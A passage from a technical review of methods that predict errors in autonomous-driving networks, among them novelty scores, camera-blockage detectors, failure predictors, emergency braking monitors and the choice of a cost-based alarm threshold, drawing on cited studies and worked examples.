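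The new monitor predicts collisions only up to three seconds ahead, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too late to intervene. At motorway speed, the driver has half a second to react once braking time is subtracted. A novelty score can in principle give more time because it rises when the road is unfamiliar, before there is anything to hit.

### Distance and density in a network's features

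Novelty detectors can also compare images by their features. The simplest score is the distance from a new image's features to those of the nearest training images. The DeepRoad check works this way, but it takes its features from a network trained on everyday photographs and reduces them to three numbers per image. In the version Stocco and colleagues tested, the score was the average distance to the nearest 500 of 3,000 training images. A manufacturer with millions of training images would need to store a summary of them or accept a much longer computing time.

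A density score replaces the stored images with a statistical description of each class. Suppose motorway images average 5 on one feature, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 on another, with a standard deviation of 2. An image with the values 7 and 1 and an image with the values 5 and 3 are both a distance of 2 from the average. But the first is four standard deviations away and the second only one, so a density score flags the first and accepts the second. The road-surface tests by Cordes and Broszio used a simpler, related method, with one typical point per class and the same scale for every feature.

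Some kinds of road also vary more than others, so one fixed distance threshold does not suit them all. One remedy is to divide the new image's average distance from its neighbours by the average distance between those neighbours. An image that is 2 away from its neighbours scores 10 if they are motorway images 0.2 apart, but only 1, which is not unusual, if they are rural road images 2 apart.

Wurst, Flores Fernández and colleagues (2020), in *An Entropy Based Outlier Score and its Application to Novelty Detection*, applied such scores to road types. They used 5,447 motorway locations in Bavaria as the known roads and tested rural roads and three kinds of city street around Ingolstadt. They drew each location from OpenStreetMap data as a 100-metre square seen from above, with grey lanes and white markings, and compared the drawings directly instead of using a classifier's features. The scores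 detected living streets, where traffic moves at walking pace, most reliably and rural roads least reliably, because rural roads look more like motorways.

They also scored a route that leaves the motorway and enters the city, much like the running example. Most of the motorway section counted as familiar, except where lanes were added, merged or branched off. Most of the city section counted as unfamiliar, but the first stretch after the motorway looked more familiar than the rest because it had two lanes each way, with the two directions separated. This is the stretch where a driver would need the alarm. Camera images might reveal more, for instance through signs and buildings, or less, because they do not show the junction from above.

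Wurst and colleagues propose a score that treats a road as familiar if its nearest neighbours also have it among theirs. They note that a large group of similar unfamiliar roads can escape detection because the roads are neighbours of one another. A car that kept adding its latest images to the comparison set could therefore soon treat a new kind of road as familiar.

The design closest to an error detector for a road-type classifier comes from Liu and others (2023), as described in the review *Study of Contactless Computer Vision-Based Road Condition Estimation Methods* (Subramanian and Büker, 2024). Liu's group trained a ResNet18 to distinguish six road structures within the operational design domain. A second stage compares the features of each new image with those of the training images to estimate whether the structure lies outside the domain. The same network provides both the class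 and the novelty score, with little extra computation. As with ConfidNet, though, the score may miss anything the classifier has learned to ignore. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) also found, for two other driving tasks, that access to internal features does not guarantee better detection.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong classes

Even a perfect novelty detector can miss classification errors and raise false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images show an unfamiliar kind of road, and the classifier gets 20 of these wrong, along with 30 of the 950 familiar images. A detector that flags exactly the 50 unfamiliar images raises 30 false alarms on those classified correctly and misses the 30 errors on familiar images, out of 50 errors in total.

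False alarms of this kind are likely whenever a car travels to a new region. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* notes that lane markings, sign designs and signal layouts vary from place to place. For example, motorway signs change from blue to green when a car crosses from Germany into Switzerland, but the road is still a motorway. In the WILDS test, object recognition was still about 86 per cent accurate in a new location, so a detector that flagged every image from that location would have raised a false alarm about six times in seven.

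SelfOracle showed the same effect. Its false alarms rose from 4.6 per cent of windows in familiar conditions to 12 per cent in changed ones, and Stocco and colleagues explain that mild rain or fog often did not make the car fail. Subramanian and Büker report a similar imbalance in a monitor for laser-based positioning. The monitor was always right when it classified the car as inside its domain, but only 24 per cent of its "outside" classifications were correct.

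The missed errors have a different cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes weak regions inside the range of the training data, where a model has learned too little or learned something false. It also describes conditions that lie inside the operational design domain but outside the training data. A novelty detector may detect these conditions, but inputs from the weak regions resemble the training data, so errors there are left to confidence scores, map checks and the other methods.

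Whether a scene counts as unfamiliar also depends on whether engineers compare the pixels or the road itself. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a 2023 paper, distinguishes the distribution of pixels that a camera delivers from the distribution of weather, road features and traffic that people use to describe a domain. Dusk changes almost every pixel in the image of a familiar motorway, although the road type stays the same. When the motorway ends, very few pixels may change at first, even though the car has left its domain.

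Tests can hide this difference. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trained a detector to separate ordinary city roads from damaged ones and obtained a nearly perfect AUROC. However, the ordinary and damaged roads came from different datasets, recorded with different cameras in different countries. The paper concludes that the score reflects the difference between the datasets more than any ability to recognise damage. The detector also flagged ordinary lane markings. A test that takes its motorway images from one camera and its images of unfamiliar roads from another would have the same flaw.

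### Glare, fog, dirt and blockage

A general novelty score may also be unreliable for detecting an obscured camera. Thick fog or a sheet of paper over the lens can leave a nearly uniform image, which an autoencoder may reconstruct quite well. *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* tested several kinds of novelty detector on driving images with sensor faults, dirt on the lens, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in all of them. Manufacturers therefore train separate networks to detect these problems directly.

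Like Tesla, the chipmaker NVIDIA has built a system that detects poor camera visibility. Its network, ClearSightNet, labels regions of each image as blurred, blocked, sky or clean, and outputs the percentage of the image affected, according to *Camera Blindness Detection Sample (ClearSightNet)*. Sky needs its own label because a blank patch of sky can look much like a blocked lens. NVIDIA reports that the network takes about 0.7 milliseconds per image on a separate graphics processor, and suggests that a car could use the result to disable automation, ask the driver to clean the lens or lower the confidence of other networks.

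The percentage of the image that is blocked can mislead on its own. A spot of mud that covers 1 per cent of the image matters little if it blocks only sky, but in the middle of the image it can hide the whole junction at the end of the motorway. A warning rule should therefore use the position of the blocked region as well as its size.

Dirt on the lens is easier to identify from several consecutive images than from one. The patent *Camera blockage detection for autonomous driving systems* (2020) describes a method that first marks suspicious regions in each image, then scores them by how they correspond across images. Dirt stays in the same place in the picture, while nearby parts of the road shift as the car moves. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and taking five images a second moves six metres between images. The method probably works less well near the centre of the picture,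 where distant objects also hardly move.

A US patent application published in June 2023, *Deep Learning Based Operational Domain Verification Using Camera-Based Inputs*, combines obstruction, visibility and road scene in a single network. For obstruction it draws on earlier work at NVIDIA, which Seo, Bajpayee and colleagues (2022) patented in *Deep neural network processing for sensor blindness detection in autonomous machine applications*. Shared early layers extract the features, and separate output layers use them to estimate:

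- how much of the view is obscured, and whether the cause is sun, fog, mud, a leaf, a broken lens or something else
- how far the camera can see
- the light level and the condition of the road surface
- whether a tunnel, construction zone, toll plaza or blocked lane lies ahead, and at what distance.

The software then weights these outputs to choose a level of automation, and obstruction can carry the highest weight. This is sensible because a muddy lens also makes the network's other outputs unreliable. If the image is unusable, the car can hand control back to the driver or stop. Under the patent application, the car would rely on the camera only at Levels 0 and 1 when visibility is 20 metres or less. The application allows Level 3 at a visibility of 1,000 metres in one passage, but in another it limits Level 3 motorway driving to visibility above 4,000 metres. It describes possible designs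 and is not evidence that any car uses them or that they work well.

Poor visibility shortens the time the driver has to react. If fog limits the view to 100 metres, a queue comes into view only 25 metres before a car at motorway speed must brake, which leaves the driver less than a second. An alarm about the fog itself can come much earlier, before any queue or junction is in sight.

An automated car that loses one camera can still drive itself in some conditions. Subramanian and Büker describe a 2018 proposal for a restricted operational domain, which shrinks as equipment fails. If the front camera is impaired, the software removes from the domain everything that only the front camera can detect. The software would then treat any road type identified only through that camera as unknown, whatever the classifier outputs.

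### Roadworks as an exit from the domain

Roadworks are a common reason for leaving the operational design domain, and engineers can train a network to recognise them instead of waiting for a novelty score to rise. Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker (2026), in *Operational Design Domain Exit Detection and Risk Assessment for Roadworks Scenarios*, adapted an object detector with ROADWork, a dataset of work zones. From the objects it finds, their software calculates three values for each image:

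- the distance to the nearest roadworks object
- the probability that the image shows roadworks, with more weight on objects that fill more of it
- a risk score that combines distance and probability and takes account of workers and moving work vehicles.

The risk score is meant to help the car choose a suitable manoeuvre for reaching a safe state. A single misread cone could make all three values jump, so the researchers smooth them with an exponential moving average:

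new average = a × latest value + (1 − a) × previous average.

The constant a sets how quickly the average follows a change. With a = 0.2, if the probability jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average reaches 0.2 at the first image, 0.36 at the second and 0.83 at the eighth. At five images a second, an alarm threshold of 0.8 would delay the warning by 1.4 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels 42 metres.

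Subramanian and colleagues tried the method on a car approaching a work zone along a straight road and on a car meeting one suddenly after a turn. They report that the method detected the exits in advance and produced risk values that people could interpret. The evaluation was qualitative, so it gives no rates of false alarms or missed roadworks. Warning the operator in time is harder in the sudden case, because the car sees much less of the road ahead and smoothing still delays the warning.

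A dedicated detector of this kind could correct errors that a road-type classifier makes at roadworks, such as the interstate that Li and colleagues' network took for a junction on a local road. It cannot help with an exit that nobody listed, but engineers can list the end of a motorway, and the 2023 patent application describes a way to label the distance to it. For example, someone marks the image in which the car enters a tunnel, and software works backwards through the recording, using satellite positions or motion sensors to add up the distance travelled between images. An image taken 100 metres before the end-of-motorway sign would receive the label "100 metres" in the same way. A network trained on such labels might warn the driver before the sign, while the class "motorway" is still correct.

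## Predicting errors in lane detection, steering and braking

A car that has correctly identified a motorway can still misplace a lane line, steer too little in a bend or brake too late. The networks for these tasks output positions, angles and speeds instead of classes, and these numbers are almost never exactly right. Engineers therefore have to decide how large a deviation counts as an error before they can train or test an error detector, and the threshold they choose strongly affects how good the detector appears to be.

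### What counts as an error

The error in a predicted lane line is its distance from the true line, often measured as the Chamfer distance. Software places points along both lines, finds the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other line, and averages these distances. If the predicted line runs parallel to the true one but 0.6 metres to the left, the Chamfer distance is about 0.6 metres. The average can be small even when one end of the line is far off. A predicted line that matches the true one for 40 metres and then drifts 4 metres sideways over the last ten, as it might at an exit, has a Chamfer distance of only about 0.4 metres.

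Researchers often evaluate a planned path by its average displacement error, which is the average distance between the car's planned positions and a human driver's positions at several future moments. In the earlier example of a network that holds motorway speed where a human would brake gently, the two positions are 0.25 metres apart after half a second and 9 metres apart after three seconds. The average over six half-second steps is 3.8 metres.

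Errors in steering angle and speed are simpler to identify. The software counts an error if the network's value differs from the human driver's by more than a threshold.

### Lane detection in rain, darkness and bends

Lane detection gets worse in conditions that a car can often recognise in advance. In *Interaction of road, traffic and environment in the operational design domain*, Ghaderi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) recorded the lane-detection quality that a Mobileye 6.0 driver-assistance camera reported on 9,351 sections of two-lane rural road, in six combinations of light and weather. They trained models to predict this quality from the road, traffic and surroundings, and the best model was right 81 per cent of the time.

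Rain, darkness, narrow lanes, sharp bends and worn markings contributed to poor lane detection. Ghaderi and colleagues measured wear by retroreflectivity, which is how much light from the headlights a marking reflects back towards the car. In most conditions, detection was no longer poor once this value reached 120 to 150 millicandelas per square metre per lux. The change was less clear in rain and on sharp bends, so repainting the lines may not help much there.

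A manufacturer could use such a model to mark difficult sections on a map, and the car could warn the driver before reaching them. But the quality score comes from the Mobileye system itself. It does not measure how far each detected line was from the true one, so a line that the camera misplaced with high confidence might count as well detected.

*Operational Design Domain Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems*, a field test in the Netherlands, found that lane detection was worst at night in rain under streetlights. The lane-keeping system also held the car further to the left in left-hand bends than on straight roads, and further left in lanes narrower than 2.5 metres. On a two-way Dutch road, a shift to the left brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. A monitor that checks only whether the camera has found the lines might not detect this shift.

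### Internal features compared with outputs

A network's internal features might contain signs of difficulty that are missing from its final output. In a September 2026 audit, Advani tested whether using these features makes a monitor more accurate.

The first test used LaneSegNet, which maps the surrounding lanes from camera images. Software matched the predicted lanes one to one with the true lanes within 25 metres of the car, and an image counted as an error if the average Chamfer distance between matched lanes exceeded 0.5 metres. The output monitor used only properties of the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length, curvature and smoothness, whether their width stayed constant, and whether any lane appeared twice.

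The second test used VAD, a network that plans the car's path for the next three seconds. A plan counted as an error if it deviated from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average. The output monitor read 24 numbers describing the six planned positions, the car's current motion and the driving command, such as "turn left". The monitor of internal features read 512 numbers. The table gives the AUROC for each monitor.

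| What the monitor reads | Lane map | Planned path |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs (for the path, also motion and command) | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The output monitors did better in both tests, and adding internal features did not measurably improve them. For the lane map, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in AUROC was −0.035 to +0.008. A manufacturer that buys its lane-mapping network from a supplier could therefore build a useful monitor without access to the network's internals.

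The result depends on giving the output monitor enough information. When Advani also counted planned collisions as errors, internal features reached an AUROC of 0.844. An output monitor reached 0.815 with the planned path and command, 0.753 with the car's motion and command, and 0.900 with all three. A study that tested only one of the weaker combinations would have concluded that internal access was necessary.

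A novelty score, which measures how unusual a model's internal features are, predicted LaneSegNet's errors with an AUROC of up to 0.729. For the VAD planner, similar scores reached only 0.500 and 0.526, about the same as guessing, so its errors were not concentrated in unfamiliar scenes.

Even the best monitors left many errors undetected. When the software rejected the 40 per cent of lane maps with the highest error scores, 23 per cent of the remaining maps were still wrong by more than the threshold. Rejecting the riskiest fifth of the planner's paths lowered the share of errors and collisions from 31 to 17 per cent. The lane test measured only lanes that had a match, so it ignored missing and invented lanes, even though an invented lane could be the most dangerous error at a motorway exit.

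### Telling turns from straight driving

A monitor can have a high AUROC because it recognises the kinds of driving in which errors are common, even if it cannot distinguish turns with errors from turns without them. Suppose 900 images show straight driving, with 9 errors, and 100 show turns, with 50 errors. A monitor that scores every turn 1 and every straight section 0 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all the images. Its AUROC within the turns is only 0.5, because every turn gets the same score.

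Advani found this effect when measuring whether the final direction of the planned path differed from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. The driving command alone, which indicates little more than whether the car is about to turn, gave an AUROC of 0.795. The full output monitor reached 0.922 over all images, but every monitor performed close to chance on strongly curved paths.

Sideways errors followed a similar pattern. The planned position was more than a metre to one side of the human's in 25 per cent of nearly straight paths and 52 per cent of strongly curved ones. The best AUROC was 0.91 over all paths but about 0.70 on the curved ones.

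Tests of road-type error detectors could have the same weakness. If a classifier makes most of its errors in towns, a detector that only recognises towns will score well on a mixture of towns and motorways. In use, it would raise alarms on ordinary streets and give no warning where a motorway has ended but the road still looks like one. Reporting the AUROC separately for each predicted road type would reveal the problem.

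### Learning where a driving network disagrees with people

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained one network to predict when another would disagree with a human driver. Their driving network took four camera images, a quarter of a second apart, together with the recent speed and steering-wheel angle, and predicted the current speed and angle. If A and S are the human's angle and speed, and Â and Ŝ the network's, a failure occurred when

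|A − Â| ≥ Tₐ or |S − Ŝ| ≥ Tₛ.

The researchers tried three pairs of thresholds: 5 degrees and 2 km/h, 7 degrees and 3 km/h, and 10 degrees and 5 km/h. To give the driver some notice, they labelled a moment "hazardous" if a failure occurred then or at any of the next eight time steps, a span of two seconds, and "safe" otherwise. The failure predictor had almost the same design as the driving network but output one of these two labels.

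Hecker and colleagues split their data, about 150,000 short sequences recorded in Switzerland, into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part, then ran it on the second to collect failures, which provided the labels for training the predictor. They tested both networks on the third part. The second part was necessary because, as with ConfidNet, there would have been too few errors on the training data.

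In the test, the software handed the riskiest moments to a human. The researchers compared this with handing over the same amount of driving at regular intervals. The table gives their "safety gain" in per cent.

| Driving handed over | 5° and 2 km/h | 7° and 3 km/h | 10° and 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 7 | 23 | 53 |
| 25 per cent | 19 | 65 | 154 |
| 40 per cent | 35 | 116 | 350 |

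The gain probably compares the failures that remain after the handovers. Regular handovers for 40 per cent of the time would avoid about 40 per cent of failures, so a 350 per cent gain in failures avoided would mean avoiding more than 100 per cent of them. If the gain does compare remaining failures, handing over a quarter of the driving avoids about 70 per cent of failures at the loosest thresholds and 37 per cent at the strictest.

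Hecker and colleagues suggest that small irregularities in the recorded steering and speed obscure the pattern at strict thresholds. Failures are also more common at these thresholds, which limits how well any predictor can do. If half of all moments are failures, handing a tenth of the driving to the driver can avoid at most a fifth of them.

The predictor also did better than an alarm based on Monte Carlo dropout. But the test assumed that a person could take over at any moment and drive perfectly, and a real driver cannot take control for a quarter of a second and then hand it back. In the running example, a warning two seconds ahead would also be too late, because the car would be only 60 metres from the queue, which is less than its braking distance.

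The driving network failed most often at intersections, in sharp corners, in congested traffic and among pedestrians. Some of the failures at intersections indicated little danger, since the network did not know the planned route and could predict a safe left turn where the human driver turned right.

A more serious weakness of the speed label is that it can miss a failure to brake. If a human brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the speed falls by 1.8 km/h in each quarter-second step. A network that simply repeated the last recorded speed would therefore stay within even the strictest threshold at every step, and its failure to brake would not be labelled as an error. Only harder braking would produce a large enough difference, about 5.4 km/h per step in an emergency stop.

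### Using saliency maps to predict steering errors

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most influenced a network's output. A steering angle may be more trustworthy if the map highlights the lane markings than if it highlights a shadow. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019) used such maps to predict the errors of PilotNet, a small network that steers from camera images.

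They trained a second network of the same design to read each saliency map and estimate the steering error in degrees. A well-trained PilotNet would have produced too few errors to learn from, so they made the training maps with a poorly trained version. For comparison, they trained another network on the camera images. The table gives the percentage of errors above five degrees that each network caught.

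| Steering-wheel angle | From saliency maps | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 degrees | 42 | 18 |
| 30 to 60 degrees | 56 | 51 |
| 60 to 90 degrees | 68 | 68 |

Saliency maps helped most at small steering angles, which are typical of motorways, but the predictor still missed more than half of the errors there. It did better in sharp turns, but this may again be because it recognised turns, where PilotNet was often wrong. Mohseni and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so the number of needless warnings a driver would have received is unknown. They regard the results as preliminary and suggest that saliency maps work better than Hecker's method, but the two studies used different networks and data.

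### Uncertainty in steering networks

Steering networks can also run as an ensemble. Because their outputs are angles, the uncertainty is the variance of those outputs, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If five networks output 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, the mean is 2 and the variance is 0.4. If they output −6, 0, 2, 4 and 10 degrees, the mean is still 2 but the variance is 27.2. The car would steer in the same direction in both cases, but the second set would be much more likely to trigger an alarm.

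*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares ensembles and dropout with SelfOracle, which raises an alarm when it rebuilds a camera image badly. The comparison used 265 recorded failures in which a simulated car left the track. Some happened in extreme weather, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and the rest in sunshine after researchers had deliberately damaged the steering network or its training.

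The table averages the results for warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Method | Failures predicted (per cent) | Alarms that were correct (per cent) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94 | 78 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94 | 96 | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92 | 37 | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79 | 60 | 12.8 ms |

Five networks were enough to predict nearly all the failures, and they ran faster than SelfOracle. The small ensemble predicted 100 per cent of failures one second ahead and 84 per cent three seconds ahead, compared with 94 and 64 per cent for SelfOracle. ThirdEye, another monitor, uses maps of the network's attention. It predicted 88 per cent of failures, but only 24 per cent of its alarms were correct and it was about 105 times slower than the ensembles.

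SelfOracle did poorly with faulty networks in sunshine, where it predicted 57 per cent of failures, compared with 92 per cent for the five networks. The images looked familiar, so a novelty score gave little warning. In extreme weather, SelfOracle predicted 95 per cent of failures and 72 per cent of its alarms were correct. The five networks predicted every failure there, but only 42 per cent of their alarms were correct.

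The drives with faulty networks may exaggerate how well an ensemble can predict failures. The failures came from recordings made for earlier research, and the new ensembles scored the recorded images but had not steered the car. Their members may have disagreed because the car was already drifting out of its lane. If so, the disagreement showed that a failure was under way and might not have revealed one before it affected the steering.

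It is also unclear how reliable the false-alarm figures are. Grewal and colleagues say in one passage that they counted false alarms on normal sunny drives, with one such drive for each set of failures, but in another they attribute the low share of correct alarms to measurement in abnormal conditions. The car always drove at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), and they consider three seconds enough to prevent a failure at that speed. After allowing for braking, a driver would have about 1.9 seconds to react, far more than on a motorway.

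A steering network can also produce a confidence score without an ensemble. Delavari, Khalil and Kwon (2025), in *CARIL*, divided the range of steering angles into 11 intervals and added a second output that gives the probability of each. In an example from the driving simulator CARLA, confidence was 95 per cent while the car was in its lane and 47 per cent once the car began to leave the lane. This is a single example, and confidence fell only when the car was already off course.

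The software uses the probabilities to correct the steering. If the second output has a confidence of at least 90 per cent and clearly conflicts with the steering angle, the software replaces that angle with one from the more probable interval. If confidence is below 50 per cent and the probabilities are widely spread, it keeps the original angle. A warning to the driver would make most sense in this last case. Delavari and colleagues mention handing over control as a possible fallback, but they did not test one. They switched off the brakes for all test drives.

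### Predicting when a test driver will take over

A predictor can learn from disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends and a person takes control, instead of comparing individual steering angles. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) used 2,549 disengagements from six months of BMW test drives around Munich. In some, the car's safety system returned control, and in others the safety driver decided to intervene. For comparison, Kuhn selected the same number of driving stretches without a disengagement. Each recording lasted ten seconds.

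Three networks each estimated the probability of failure from the latest three seconds of one kind of data. The first used the car's motion, the second its planned paths and the third the changes between camera images. The software then averaged the three probabilities. The table gives the results over all times from seven seconds before a disengagement onwards.

| Data | Accuracy (per cent) | AUROC |
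|---|---|---|
| Motion | 78.8 | 0.852 |
| Planned paths | 79.6 | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 85.1 | 0.915 |
| All three | 89.1 | 0.956 |

The combined predictor caught more than 86 per cent of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with false alarms in fewer than 15 per cent of the uneventful recordings. TUM's announcement about an earlier version, *New early warning system for self-driving cars*, gives an accuracy of over 85 per cent up to seven seconds in advance. In it, TUM professor Eckehard Steinbach explains the approach: "we completely ignore what the car thinks". The predictor looks for patterns that preceded earlier disengagements, regardless of what the driving software reports about its own state.

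In ordinary driving, where disengagements are rare, false alarms would far outnumber correct warnings. If there were one disengagement an hour, 359 of the hour's 360 ten-second stretches would end without one. The predictor would raise false alarms in 15 per cent of those, or about 54 for each disengagement. Kuhn's test could not show this because half of its recordings ended in a disengagement.

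Low speed was an important clue that a disengagement was coming. The cars were slower on average than in uneventful driving, and they began to brake about six seconds beforehand. The motion network tended to miss disengagements at higher speeds and to raise false alarms when a car was driving slowly without trouble. It would probably miss the end of the motorway in the running example, where the car keeps a steady speed. Camera images might help, but all the recordings came from the Munich area, so the camera network may have learned to recognise particular places.

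A disengagement is a better sign of danger than a steering difference of a few degrees, but it also depends on how cautious the safety driver is. Kuhn notes that many disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Some causes, such as a pedestrian stepping suddenly into the road, may be impossible to predict seven seconds ahead.

Kuhn also describes an earlier experiment by Fridman and others, who ran a separate steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot and watched for large differences between the two steering angles. The method predicted Autopilot disengagements five seconds ahead with 90 per cent accuracy. It requires two good networks of different designs and, like an ensemble, misses any error that both networks make.

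### Failing to brake and braking for nothing

A car can fail to brake for a real obstacle or brake hard for one that does not exist. Needless braking can injure passengers and cause a collision with the vehicle behind (*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, 2020). A monitor that prevents one of these two errors can easily cause the other.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures both errors by the braking they involve. For a false detection, it multiplies the average deceleration the car would need by the time the detection lasts. At 30 metres per second, a false obstacle 100 metres ahead requires a deceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared. If it disappears after 0.4 seconds, the car has needlessly slowed by 1.8 metres per second.

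When the car misses a real object, the measure is the highest deceleration needed while the error lasts. In the running example, stopping for the queue requires a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared from 300 metres away, 3 from 150 metres and 6 from 75 metres. The same camera error therefore becomes more dangerous as the car approaches the queue.

Many failures to brake happen even though the car has detected the obstacle. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated collisions of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end driving network. In 95.9 per cent of them, the network had detected the other road user in at least half of the opportunities at distances of 5 to 35 metres. The figure for a second network, SparseDrive, was 95.8 per cent. A monitor that checked only for missed objects would have caught very few of these collisions.

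*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) found a similar gap in a model that combines camera images, language and driving. In 24 simulated scenes, a vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the vehicle in 13 scenes. Researchers could detect the hazard from the model's internal values well before its planned path changed. When they intervened to guide the model's driving, it avoided a collision in all 24 scenes.

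Internal features added little to a monitor of outputs in the audit of VAD, which seems to conflict with this result, but the audit tested for wrong paths in general. This study tested for one known hazard before the path had responded to it, which may be when internal values are most useful. The comparison would be stronger with a monitor that also had the model's ordinary object detections, because these might reveal the stopped vehicle just as early.

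Another approach is to give the car an independent emergency brake, which does not need to predict whether the main system will fail. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested one in simulation, counting only collisions that an ideal system could have avoided. When the vehicle ahead braked, the system missed 75 of 140,292 such collisions. When something crossed the car's path, the system braked in 76 per cent of 34,663 cases.

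In the crossing test, the system also braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless runs, or 1.1 per cent. In the test with a braking vehicle ahead, it did so in four of only 18 harmless runs. The true rate of needless braking in that test could be anywhere from about 6 to 48 per cent, so the test provides almost no information about needless braking, despite the excellent detection rate.

Designers must also choose what a car does when its monitor is unsure about a detected pedestrian. In an experiment in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), the car stopped whenever the monitor found an anomaly. This protects pedestrians the detector missed, but every false alarm causes an emergency stop.

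The pedestrian-braking demonstrator SMIRK takes the opposite approach. It checks whether its input resembles the training data, and if not, it rejects the detection and does not brake (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*). *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) explains that SMIRK is designed this way because a human driver can still brake if it misses a pedestrian, while needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. This argument depends on an attentive driver and would be much weaker in a car that drives itself.

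SMIRK also shows why needless braking is hard to test. Borg and colleagues worked entirely in a simulator and concluded that this particularly limits the value of their negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects its designers put in, so it lacks many of the posters, shadows and reflections on real roads that a network might mistake for a person.

Predicting that a car will brake is easier than predicting that it will brake wrongly. Kuhn describes a system by Hallac and others that used one second of sensor and vehicle data to recognise driving that tended to precede hard braking. It could warn of hard braking three seconds ahead, but it did not indicate whether the braking was justified, and it could not detect an obstacle that the car would fail to brake for. No published study appears to measure how well a monitor predicts needless braking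 by a production car.

### Why a difference from a human driver may not be dangerous

Most of the steering and planning studies treat the human driver's action as correct because it is easy to record, but two good drivers may choose different speeds or start a turn at slightly different moments. In the audit of VAD, the planned position three seconds ahead was more than a metre in front of or behind the human's in 79 per cent of the images measured, but more than a metre to one side in only 31 per cent. Most of the disagreement therefore concerned speed and timing. On an empty road, a car that drives a little more slowly than the human can have a large average displacement error without putting anyone at risk.

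A small difference can also be dangerous. A path half a metre to the right of the driver's may be harmless in a wide lane but hit a barrier in a narrow one, even though the displacement error is the same. The driver can be wrong too, for example by looking at a phone and failing to brake when the network correctly plans to, and the network's plan is then labelled an error.

A perception error is an equally imperfect sign of danger. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* therefore scores its monitor twice, once against the pedestrian detector's errors and once by the accidents the monitor prevents. The emergency brake responds only to people within a danger zone in front of the car. If the detector misses someone standing well outside that zone, the miss counts as an error in the first score, but the car can continue safely.

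Advani tried two labels that were closer to physical danger. The first counted a path as a failure if it passed within a metre of another road user. Internal features and outputs predicted this almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.703, far below the 0.924 for disagreement with the human driver. The second counted a path as a failure if it touched the edge of the road when the human's path did not, and the output monitor predicted this with an AUROC of 0.818.

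Even these labels describe paths that the car never drove. The recordings show what other road users did around the human driver, who might have prompted them to slow down or move aside. When the network drives in a simulator, the other vehicles can react to it, and their reactions can turn a near miss into a collision or prevent the near miss. The outcome therefore depends partly on how realistically the simulator models those vehicles.

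## Setting the alarm threshold

Lowering an error detector's alarm threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how harmful missed errors and false alarms are and on how often the classifier is wrong, so engineers cannot determine it from the detector's AUROC.

### Weighing a false alarm against a missed error

Suppose the detector estimates that the current road type is wrong with probability p. If the car raises an alarm, the alarm is false with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If the car stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_missed. The alarm is cheaper when

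p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the car should warn the driver when the probability of an error is above 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent, so the car should warn the driver even when the road type is very probably right. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule for any choice between two actions and gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

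This version of the rule assumes that a correct alarm costs nothing. Elkan's general formula allows for a cost, here C_true:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed − C_true).

A correct alarm still leads to a loss when the driver cannot prevent the harm. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed error has a loss of 99, and the driver prevents the harm after only one in three correct alarms. The average loss for a correct alarm is then 66, and the alarm threshold rises from 1 to 2.9 per cent. If every alarm comes too late to help, the loss for a correct alarm (C_true) is at least as large as the loss for a missed error (C_missed), so the car should never sound the alarm.

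C_missed also varies from one error to the next. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* measured perception errors by the braking or steering they involved, and 65 to 93 per cent fell below its chosen critical levels. A single average value of C_missed would hide the critical errors, so a car could instead use a lower alarm threshold when the classifier outputs "motorway" at 108 km/h than when it outputs "urban road" at 30 km/h.

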